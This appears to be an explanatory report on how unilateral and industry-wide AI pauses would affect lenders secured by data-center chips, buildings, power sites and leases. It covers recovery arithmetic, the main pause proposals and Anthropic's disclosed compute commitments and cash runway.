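# What an AI pause would do to data-center collateral: one lab stopping compared with the whole industry stopping

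## What secures a data-center loan, and what does a lender get if the borrower defaults?

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Companies increasingly borrow to build these centers. *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of the disputes it expects, puts new borrowing in 2025 at $200 billion or more. Lenders protect themselves with collateral, which is property or contract rights they may take if the borrower defaults (breaks the terms of the loan).

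An AI pause would test that protection. In a unilateral pause, one AI company stops or delays training new frontier models (the most capable ones) while its rivals continue, and those rivals may well want its equipment. In an industry-wide pause, all the leading companies stop or slow together, by agreement or by government order, so the most likely buyers of AI equipment leave the market at once. No industry-wide pause has happened. Creditors' losses in one would depend first on what they have a claim to.

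### The borrower

Most of these deals involve either a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a neocloud, a smaller company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. The borrower is often a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that the sponsors create for a single deal to borrow the money, own the equipment and lease it out. For Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, the SPV borrowed about $27 billion and leases the site to Meta. Meta owns 20% of the SPV, and the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80%.

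If a court treats the SPV as a separate company, the sponsor's other creditors cannot reach the SPV's assets, and the SPV's lenders cannot reach the sponsor's other assets unless the sponsor has guaranteed the debt. The arrangement can also keep the loan off the AI company's balance sheet if, according to Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market*, the company neither controls the SPV's management nor holds decisive votes.

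CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a fairly typical security package. A CoreWeave subsidiary borrowed up to $3.1 billion in May 2026 to buy GPU servers for particular customers. The lenders hold a claim on substantially all the subsidiary's assets, a pledge of all its shares, and a guarantee from the parent company. If the borrower defaults, the share pledge lets the lenders sell the whole subsidiary with its machines running and its contracts in place.

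### Four layers of collateral

| Layer | Useful life | Can it move? | Who else could use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Disputed: two to six years | Yes, at a cost | Other AI companies and clouds |
| Building and cooling | Several generations of chips | No | Another AI tenant; others after costly conversion |
| Land with a power connection | As long as the grid rights last | No | Any heavy user of electricity |
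| The tenant's lease payments | The contract term: about three years for some chip rentals, often 15 for buildings | On paper, if the lease allows it | Nobody: the value depends on the tenant |

Chips and servers are the most expensive part of a data center. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a modern rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million installed. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that, and land, building, power and cooling make up most of the rest. The chips also lose their value first, though estimates of how fast vary. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years. Its rival Nebius uses four, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an investor's essay. Quinn Emanuel reports that project lawyers and engineers generally assume three to four years, and some analysts two to three.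 Part of the disagreement is about what counts as useful, because owners can move older chips to less demanding tasks, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out.

A lender can, in principle, repossess the chips and move them, but moving them is expensive. Data Gravity cites estimates that servers two or three years old sell for 50–70% of their price new if the buyer takes over the cluster as it runs. That falls to roughly 30–50% if the seller has to remove, re-certify and split up the machines, and the buyer must also pay to install them in another building. These estimates are rough guesses, since the broadest public record of used-GPU sales covers only $26.3 million over three years. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that lenders in that deal worry the chips SpaceX will lease might end up in orbit, where nobody could reclaim them.

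A seized cluster is also worth less to the lender if its staff leave. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, puts the failure rate of data-center GPUs at about 9% a year and argues that much of the knowledge needed to keep a large cluster productive is in its operators' heads.

The building will outlast several sets of chips. No standard figure exists for how long it can serve as an AI site, but lenders who size their debt to a 15-year lease assume it will last at least that long. Builders design the cooling, wiring and floor plan around racks of GPUs. These features make the building attractive to another AI tenant, but Quinn Emanuel warns that converting it to ordinary cloud computing is expensive and complex.

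Land with a working power connection has the widest range of possible users. A new grid connection can take up to five years, and buying a site that already has one avoids that wait. Several Bitcoin miners, for example, now offer their grid connections to AI tenants. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects the recoverable value in failed neoclouds to lie in these sites and connection rights, with the GPUs marked down like inventory. This is one commentator's forecast, but if it is right, a lender whose claim covers only the chips would recover little of that value.

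Lenders care most about the fourth layer, the tenant's payments. A bond rating for a data center is essentially a rating of its lease (Clifford Chance, *The Data Center Lease is the Bond*, 2026), and the tenant's own credit limits how high that rating can go. According to Data Gravity, CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate when a hyperscaler's contract backed the loan, and 4.5 points over on broadly similar hardware when the two customers were below investment grade (the grade that rating agencies give to safer debt). The loans differ in other ways too, but the chips are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* describes the debt as a loan against a contract, with the hardware providing a floor on what the lender can recover.

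When the customer contract lasts at least as long as the loan, the lender needs the chip market only if the customer stops paying. The neocloud Lambda borrowed $926 million in 2026 on terms that repay the whole debt by the end of 2030, in step with one customer's payments, according to BCR's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to the law firm Kirkland (2026). For the last two years, the lenders are relying on those customers to renew or on new customers to rent the capacity.

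The right to collect rent can pass to a lender or to a buyer of the site only if the lease permits it. Clifford Chance therefore advises landlords to get the tenant's acknowledgement of the lender's claim in advance, along with an agreement that keeps the lease in force through a foreclosure. Neither helps if the tenant has stopped paying. Because the borrower pays interest out of the rent, a default will often mean that the fourth layer has already failed and the lender has only the other three left.

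### From missed payment to payout

Loans usually run into trouble before the borrower misses a payment. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan requires the borrower's available cash flow to stay at least 1.35 times the debt payments due, and it also counts certain adverse events in the borrower's main customer contracts as defaults. A customer's difficulties can therefore put the borrower in default while it is still paying on time. Lenders often respond by loosening the terms. At the end of 2025, one group cut the minimum cash CoreWeave had to hold to $100 million for certain months of 2026 and postponed a test of its debt coverage, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026).

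If the borrower misses a payment and has no grace period left, the lenders can agree to a standstill, in which they hold off for a set time while the parties negotiate, or they can accelerate the debt, which makes the whole balance due at once. Acceleration is risky for everyone because many data-center loans contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan is a default on the borrower's others. It may also push the borrower into bankruptcy. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically bars creditors from seizing the borrower's assets without the court's permission. A lender can ask for that permission on the ground that its collateral is losing value and it isn't being compensated for the loss. The loss of value should not be hard to show when the collateral is chips.

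The lender can then seize the collateral, and how it does so depends on the layer. American commercial law lets it repossess chips and other movable property without going to court, so long as it does not breach the peace. Chambers' *Private Credit 2026* (2026), a practice guide for lawyers, calls this self-help. To take land and buildings, the lender must foreclose on the mortgage under the law of the state where they are located, and a court may appoint a receiver to run the site in the meantime. A lender with a share pledge can avoid both processes by selling the SPV itself, which takes around six to eight weeks in a typical public sale. Most often, private lenders settle out of court and "take the keys", swapping some of their debt for ownership of the company.

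The lender can then rent out the collateral or sell it to recover its money. McNulty reports that lenders on a $5 billion xAI loan from June 2025 have the right to take over Colossus, a 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until the debt is repaid. Renting avoids selling into a bad market, but it makes a credit fund responsible for running a cluster. A sale usually requires at least ten days' notice and must be "commercially reasonable", a vague standard that courts apply after the sale. For large and unusual collateral, a reasonable process may take far longer than ten days, and a lender who rushes it can lose the right to claim any shortfall.

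The last step is dividing the proceeds. New York law, which governs most large American loans, sets the order for movable property in the New York State Senate's *Application of Proceeds of Disposition; Liability for Deficiency and Right to Surplus*. The costs of seizing and selling the property are paid first, then the debt owed to the lender who made the sale, then the debts of any lower-ranking lenders who asked for their share in time. Debt that is paid earlier in this order is called senior, and debt that is paid later is called junior. The recovery rate is the share of the debt owed at default that creditors eventually get back. If a sale leaves $5 billion after costs, against $4 billion of senior debt and $2 billion of junior debt, the recovery rate is 100% for the senior lenders, 50% for the junior lenders and 83% overall.

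Any surplus from the sale goes to the borrower, so the lender gets no more than it is owed. The borrower still owes any shortfall, but an SPV that has lost its only assets can't pay it. Some deals therefore add a parent guarantee, or a residual value guarantee in which a third party promises to cover some or all of the shortfall.

### The specimen loan and the arithmetic of loss

The specimen loan is an invented example in which an SPV owes $6 billion, secured by chips that would sell for $8 billion in a normal market and have four years of useful life left. The loan has a single class of lenders and no guarantor. Its loan-to-value ratio, the debt divided by the market value of the collateral, is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

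If selling were free, the lenders would get all their money back as long as the chips fetched $6 billion, so prices could fall 25% before they lost anything. Selling is not free. With costs of 10% of the sale price, the chips have to fetch $6.67 billion to leave $6 billion, and the cushion shrinks to 16.7%. The general rule is:

**Break-even price fall = 1 − loan-to-value ratio ÷ (1 − selling costs)**

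A ratio of 75% is within the range of real deals, though most published figures compare debt with cost, not with resale value. The vehicle that buys chips for xAI's Colossus 2 planned to raise $12.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion of equity, making debt 62.5% of the total. CoreWeave's first big loan, in 2023, reportedly covered about 70%, and Hyperion's debt is 90% of the money raised, backed by Meta's lease and guarantee. In a stylized example, Les Barclays's *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)* assumes more cautious lenders, who advance 50–60% of what the chips would bring in an orderly liquidation, and up to 70% where the contracts are strong. Some lenders do not track the ratio at all. Data Gravity searched the credit agreement for CoreWeave's August 2026 loan and did not find the term "loan-to-value", so a fall in chip prices would apparently not put that borrower in default by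 itself.

Delay reduces the lenders' cushion even if the market holds steady. If the chips in the example lose value evenly over their four years, they lose $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Repayments of $1.5 billion a year would keep the loan at 75% of the chips' value. If payments stop and a standstill or court case lasts twelve months, the lenders are owed $6 billion, plus interest, against chips worth $6 billion. After selling costs, they recover 90% of the principal.

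Default is only a possibility when the loan is made, so lenders weight the loss by its likelihood:

**Expected loss = debt owed × probability of default × (1 − recovery rate)**

The last term is the loss given default. A pause can change both the probability of default and the recovery rate, and the two changes may offset each other. A lab that stops alone may become less able to pay its rent while its rivals, still short of computing power, bid up the price of the chips it gives up, which would raise the recovery rate. The figures below apply the formula to the example loan, using illustrative default probabilities and prices.

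| Situation | Probability of default | Chips sell for | Recovery rate after 10% costs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant likely to pay, few buyers | 5% | $4bn | 60% | $120m |
| Tenant shaky, many buyers | 20% | $6bn | 90% | $120m |
| Tenant shaky, few buyers | 20% | $4bn | 60% | $480m |

The first and second loans have the same expected loss, but a lender who looked only at the chance of default would rate the second four times as risky. Because the terms multiply, the third loan's expected loss is four times that of either.

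## What kinds of pause are proposed, and which uses of computing would each one stop?

A pause affects a data-center lender by limiting what the tenant can do with its chips. An AI company that has to stop one kind of work may well keep paying its rent if it can switch the chips to other work that brings in revenue. If it has to leave them idle, it is renting machines that earn nothing, and a new tenant under the same rule would be no better off.

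Proposals for an AI pause differ widely in what they would stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "pacing", the word now popular in Washington and San Francisco, has no agreed meaning. Leicht takes it to mean choosing how fast AI development goes, whereas a pause would halt it. The choice of term matters less to lenders than which uses of computing must stop. The main division is between inference, which is computing used to run existing models, mostly for customers, and training and capabilities R&D, which is computing used to build more capable models, including experiments.

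If a rule binds only the leading AI companies, a lender can still rent seized chips to somebody else for any purpose, but if it binds the chips themselves, the next tenant has to obey it too.

### Delays and waiting periods

The mildest proposal is to postpone a single training run. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed its next model's pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) until January at the earliest, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The lab's other research can continue during such a delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors much stronger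 measures.

The effect is so small partly because algorithms keep improving while the training run is delayed, and the lab can use all the improvements at once when the run starts. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) calls this build-up a software overhang. Meanwhile, the lab can use its chips to run experiments and serve customers, and it still needs the chips for the postponed run. A short delay should therefore barely reduce its demand for computing.

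A waiting period restricts what a lab may do with a model after training it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of creating their successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During those 14 days, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

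Capabilities research also continues during the wait, using the best model already in use, which is usually only slightly behind the new one. For this reason, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland similarly estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

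A stricter variant is a freeze, which bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a waiting period or a freeze with a limit on research computing. Without such a limit, a waiting period changes which model runs on the chips but has little effect on how many chips a lab wants.

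### Moving computing from research to customers

Other proposals would limit the computing itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the US government four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. One simple way to enforce it is to require companies to spend 100% of their computing on inference for outside customers.
- Minimum shares, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish. At most 5% would remain for capabilities R&D.
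- A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk.

The group sees the first option as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation. The group would then move to the second or third, and eventually the fourth, as regulators became able to enforce them.

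*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also published by the AI Futures Project, explains in more detail how to shift computing from one use to another. Under this proposal, each company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, the type of chip, the hours used, and the model or data involved. It would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 GPU, and sort the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. Any job that helps make models more capable would count as capabilities R&D, even if it also makes them safer. Spare chips, chips that are down, and new racks not yet in service would count as idle.

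The company would publish the resulting shares, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities R&D. They concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat, for instance by labeling capabilities work as something else. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further safeguards.

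The second half of the proposal is to move computing out of capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with an example company:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The shares are rounded, so they do not add up to exactly 100%. Larsen and Dean also count any customer service as capabilities work if the company later trains on data from it. On that wider measure, the share falls from 66% to 20%.

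In this example the company gives up no chips, and the idle share stays the same. About 70% of the computing that leaves capabilities R&D goes to paying customers, but the company would have to sell 2.7 times as much inference as before. A 70% minimum would require it to sell 3.7 times as much, and the 100% rule about five times as much. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that under the 100% rule, any computing the company couldn't sell would have to stand idle. These multiples assume that the company's total computing stays constant, and another company might start from a very different split.

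Larsen and Dean estimate the delay from reallocation for a separate, slightly tighter scenario, in which capabilities R&D may use no more than 15% of computing from January 2027. Their rough estimate is a one-year delay to the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress as AI takes over AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

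A percentage cap on capabilities R&D can give a lab a reason to rent more chips. If the lab may use 15% of its computing for that research, renting more chips lets it do more, as long as it has customers or safety projects for the other 85%. A limit on the absolute amount of research computing would not give it this reason to expand. Lenders should therefore prefer the percentage cap, although people who want to slow AI down may not.

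Where the computing for safety research comes from also matters to lenders. Larsen and Dean take it from capabilities R&D, but Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that could also take it from customers. In Gan's model, the better source depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid AI progress is over. If they would gain a great deal, delaying those gains is a large loss, and it is better to take the computing from customers. If they would gain less, the lab should take some from capabilities research as well. The chips stay busy in both cases, but a lab that serves fewer customers has less revenue to pay its rent.

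### Rules that might stop only some companies

A fixed cap applies all the time. Lifland contrasts it with conditional pacing, under which a company has to slow down only in certain circumstances, such as when it fails a risk assessment. One company might then have to stop while another continued, or the same company might stop one week and resume the next.

Much of the legislation that Amodei proposes is conditional. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

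1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block releases, training or internal use that would put the public at unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
4. Companies observe the waiting period.
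5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first and third principles would add work for the companies without directly stopping computing. The second and fifth could halt a training run. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller AI companies could still rent chips for training. The federal rules would be a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to go further in most areas, so a lender could face stricter limits in one state than in another.

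The think tank IFP also favors an "if-then" approach. If automated AI research crossed a threshold of serious risk, the government would encourage companies to shift computing from that research to other uses, such as inference and new applications.

If the government blocked one company under rules like these, that company's lenders would be in much the same position as in a unilateral pause. But if the leading models all failed the same test at about the same time, the result would be an unscheduled industry-wide pause.

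### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement for a much broader halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition of countries, led by the United States and China, ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, which took about four times as much. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, so labs could not simply switch their training chips to experiments.

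Existing chips could keep running existing models, but any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A single modern rack of 72 GPUs is well over that limit, so the rule would cover practically all the chips that secure large loans. A lender could still seize a cluster and rent it out, but the tenant would need a monitored site and could use the chips only for permitted work.

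A pause could also restrict inference. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, and they accept that if it came later, governments would have to control inference as well. The AI Futures Project says that if countries agreed to an international pause without preparing ways to verify it, each might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a time. Either would be much worse for lenders than a ban on training alone, because even a tenant with plenty of customers could not serve all of them.

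The halt would also restrict foreign buyers. Coalition members would be under the same limits, and their first measure against outsiders would be export controls on AI chips. If only the United States paused, foreign AI companies could keep training and might want American chips, though export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, would still limit sales to China. Even without those controls, China might buy only a small share of American chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), so China could double its stock by buying about a ninth of America's.

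Scher and colleagues think an international halt might also need to continue for decades, far longer than the chips pledged as collateral stay useful. They acknowledge that it would be costly for industry and financial markets.

### A ban on new data centers

A ban on building data centers would limit the supply of computing but not the demand for it. Labs could train, experiment and serve customers on the chips they already had, though they would have less room to expand. A lender with a claim on a finished site would probably benefit, since nobody could build a competing one.

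Loans for unfinished sites are the exception. Unless the ban exempted projects already under way, their lenders could be left with a building that nobody is allowed to complete. Any chips on order for it would need space in an existing data center, which might not have enough power to run them even if plenty of customers wanted to rent them.

### Who favors which kind of pause

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits and can be made safe. Amodei would stop only if convinced that safe development was impossible. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), still argues for slowing down, because capabilities are advancing so fast that the work of preventing harm needs time to catch up.

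The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI R&D as soon as possible. *How to pace the US frontier* described its members as divided over whether aggressive measures should start immediately, but Lifland's December post states the group's view without that reservation. The group expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. A pause would provide some time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume AI R&D as slowly as it could without losing the race.

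Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe, and therefore how long a pause would need to last. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, while Scher and colleagues estimate around six months. The first estimate is longer partly because the AI Futures Project expects Chinese progress to slow without American models and algorithms to copy. On either estimate, competition would put pressure on the United States to end a unilateral pause well within the life of a chip. But a year without payments was enough to wipe out the cushion on the specimen loan. A pause long enough to satisfy the AI Futures Project or MIRI would probably have to be international, and could last longer than the chips.

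The table assumes that Congress would apply the waiting period, the cap and the customers-only rule to the leading American companies, and that current export controls would stay in place.

| Type of pause | Who must stop, and what | Uses that continue | Can rivals rent the freed chips? | Do foreign buyers remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of one training run | One lab, for one run | Experiments, other training, inference | Yes, though the lab will probably keep them | Yes |
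| Waiting period | Leading companies, but only in using their newest models for capabilities R&D | Research with older models, training, inference | Yes, but it frees few chips | Yes |
| Cap on capabilities R&D | Leading companies, for research above the cap | Inference, safety work, some capabilities R&D | Yes, within their own caps; smaller companies freely | Yes |
| All computing to outside customers | Leading companies, for all training and research | Inference for customers | Only to serve customers; smaller companies freely | Yes |
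| International halt (MIRI draft) | Everyone in member countries, for large training runs and restricted research | Inference, small or approved training runs | Only for permitted uses, at monitored sites | Only in member countries, under the same limits |
| Ban on new data centers | Developers, for new construction | All uses at existing sites | Yes, if there is space for them | Yes |

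## Would a lab that pauses go on paying for its computing?

Lenders need to sell collateral only if the tenant stops paying. That could happen because the tenant runs out of money or because a pause releases it from its contract. The first possibility matters more, because a landlord who wins a lawsuit over unpaid rent will collect little if the tenant is broke.

The evidence on Anthropic is unusually detailed because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed the first version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26.

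### What one lab has promised to pay

In October, Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion of committed cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). It first gave a grand total in November, and its latest figure is $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. From October 2027 through 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year.

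Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year. The first year's commitments would take slightly more than that, and the later years' would take 1.7 times as much.

Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay for computing. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. Kahn reports that it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come in June 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

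Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. Even that case includes some growth. Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon after those remarks, and it seems unable to afford the later payments without much higher revenue or a lot of new capital.

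Most of this money goes to cloud companies, which have their own landlords and lenders to pay. Amazon or Microsoft could probably keep paying theirs if Anthropic stopped paying. A neocloud such as Lambda, which also supplies Anthropic, might not be able to.

### Could a lab afford to stop alone?

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that before approving a launch, an AI company's board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue. Anthropic could easily pay its bills for 90 days without any revenue. Its commitments for that period would cost about $17 billion at the first year's rate, and its other cash costs would be roughly $6 billion. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

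Whether Anthropic could keep paying through a longer pause would depend on its revenue. The table below illustrates this, starting from Anthropic's position at the end of September 2026. In it, other costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations. Anthropic raises no new money and rents nothing beyond what it has already signed for, and its commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 fall due evenly over that period.

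| Annual revenue during the pause | Left for computing each year | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $102bn (up by half) | $79bn | After 2030 |
| $68bn (unchanged) | $45bn | After about two and a half years |
| $45bn (down by a third) | $23bn | After just under two years |

The payments will probably rise gradually, so the cash would last somewhat longer than the table suggests. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, and in November it and some existing shareholders planned to sell up to $64 billion of shares. Even so, a lab in this position could survive a pause of several months much more easily than one of several years.

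Pausing alone makes the bottom row more likely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that went a year without a new model would be selling an old product against several newer ones. Customers who pay by use could switch almost immediately, and investors could put their money into rivals.

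Anthropic's recent results suggest how quickly this might happen. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the slowdown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it largely to a period when customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Some observers attribute it to seasonal effects instead. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months of weaker models greatly slowed Anthropic's growth but did not shrink its revenue. A pause would leave Anthropic further behind its competitors, and for longer.

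Anthropic seems to share this worry. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the only step of its pacing plan that the company planned to take alone was letting outside evaluators work inside it. It also expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to help build better AI. A month later, it postponed its next training run anyway. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, so a short pause need not be ruinous.

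A lab that stops training can also save some money quickly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, about half its computing bill, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. During a pause, the lab could let the short rentals lapse and serve its customers from the capacity it has to pay for anyway. That would make lenders who rely on its long contracts safer, but those who financed the chips it rented by the month would need a new customer for them.

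### Would a slowdown by everyone be easier to afford?

Some commentators think a coordinated slowdown would suit the leading labs. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that it would give them time to deal with the overhangs that rapidly improving models have created. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also sees a commercial motive. Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) worry that a slowdown would entrench the largest labs just as others are trying to catch up. Amodei takes a more favorable view, saying that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

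The financial argument is that each lab spends heavily on research mainly because the others do. Research took about four-fifths of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If all the labs cut back together, none would fall behind, and each could earn money from its existing models for longer. Cigarette advertising is a similar case in economics textbooks. When the United States banned it on television and radio in 1971, the tobacco companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose.

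The argument about customers is persuasive, because a business that is unhappy with Claude has less reason to leave if no rival is about to release something much better. If the whole industry paused, labs might also find it easier to raise money than a lab that paused alone, because investors could not move to a competitor that had not paused.

The savings are more doubtful. A cigarette company can stop buying advertisements within months, but Anthropic has signed contracts for computing that run well into the 2030s. Moving a chip from research to serving customers doesn't reduce the rent on it. The lab would save on short rentals, some research staff and contracts it had not yet signed. It would still owe the $900.9 billion unless its suppliers agreed to change the terms.

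A coordinated pause could also push down the price of AI services. In the example from Larsen and Dean, the company has to sell 2.7 times as much inference. If it sold all of that, it could cut its price by up to 63% without losing revenue (1 − 1 ÷ 2.7 = 0.63). A lab that paused alone might be able to sell its spare capacity at close to the old price. If every leading lab tried to sell spare capacity at once, the price might have to fall a long way to attract enough customers, and nobody knows how far. Anthropic currently earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, and it warns in the prospectus that it may have to cut prices.

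In the first year or so of an industry-wide pause, labs would keep their customers and could live on their cash. After that, they would owe payments they had sized for rapid growth, and revenue from existing models might not have grown enough to cover them. In the illustration, Anthropic lasts about two and a half years on unchanged revenue. That is longer than a lab would last if it paused alone and lost a third of its revenue, but much shorter than the decades an international halt might need.

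Other labs' contracts and cash will differ, but any lab that signed up for computing expecting the same growth would have the same difficulty. A lab that paused alone might persuade its suppliers to postpone some payments, or find a stronger company to take over its contracts. In a long industry-wide pause, suppliers could get requests to postpone payments from all their largest AI customers at about the same time.

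### Contracts that charge for unused computing

A lab that pauses might prefer not to pay for chips it isn't using, even if it can afford to, but many of its contracts are designed to make it pay. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. A company that promised to spend $10 billion and used only $7 billion worth would owe the other $3 billion, which lawyers call a true-up.

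Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, according to Sean. The fourth row is its agreement with SpaceX, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described in May.

| Supplier | Payment | Contract runs | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 – July 2033 | True-up if it spends less |
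| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix; true-up if it spends less |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 – June 2033 | Only for Microsoft's breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX (May 2026 terms) | $1.25bn a month, less at first | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side |

Anthropic's May deal with SpaceX was for nearly $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice, so at any moment a lender could count on only about $3.75 billion in payments. A pausing lab with a contract like that could give notice without needing a legal excuse. Anthropic has since promised SpaceX far more. The October totals that Kahn reports imply roughly $120 billion, and the newer terms may be harder to escape.

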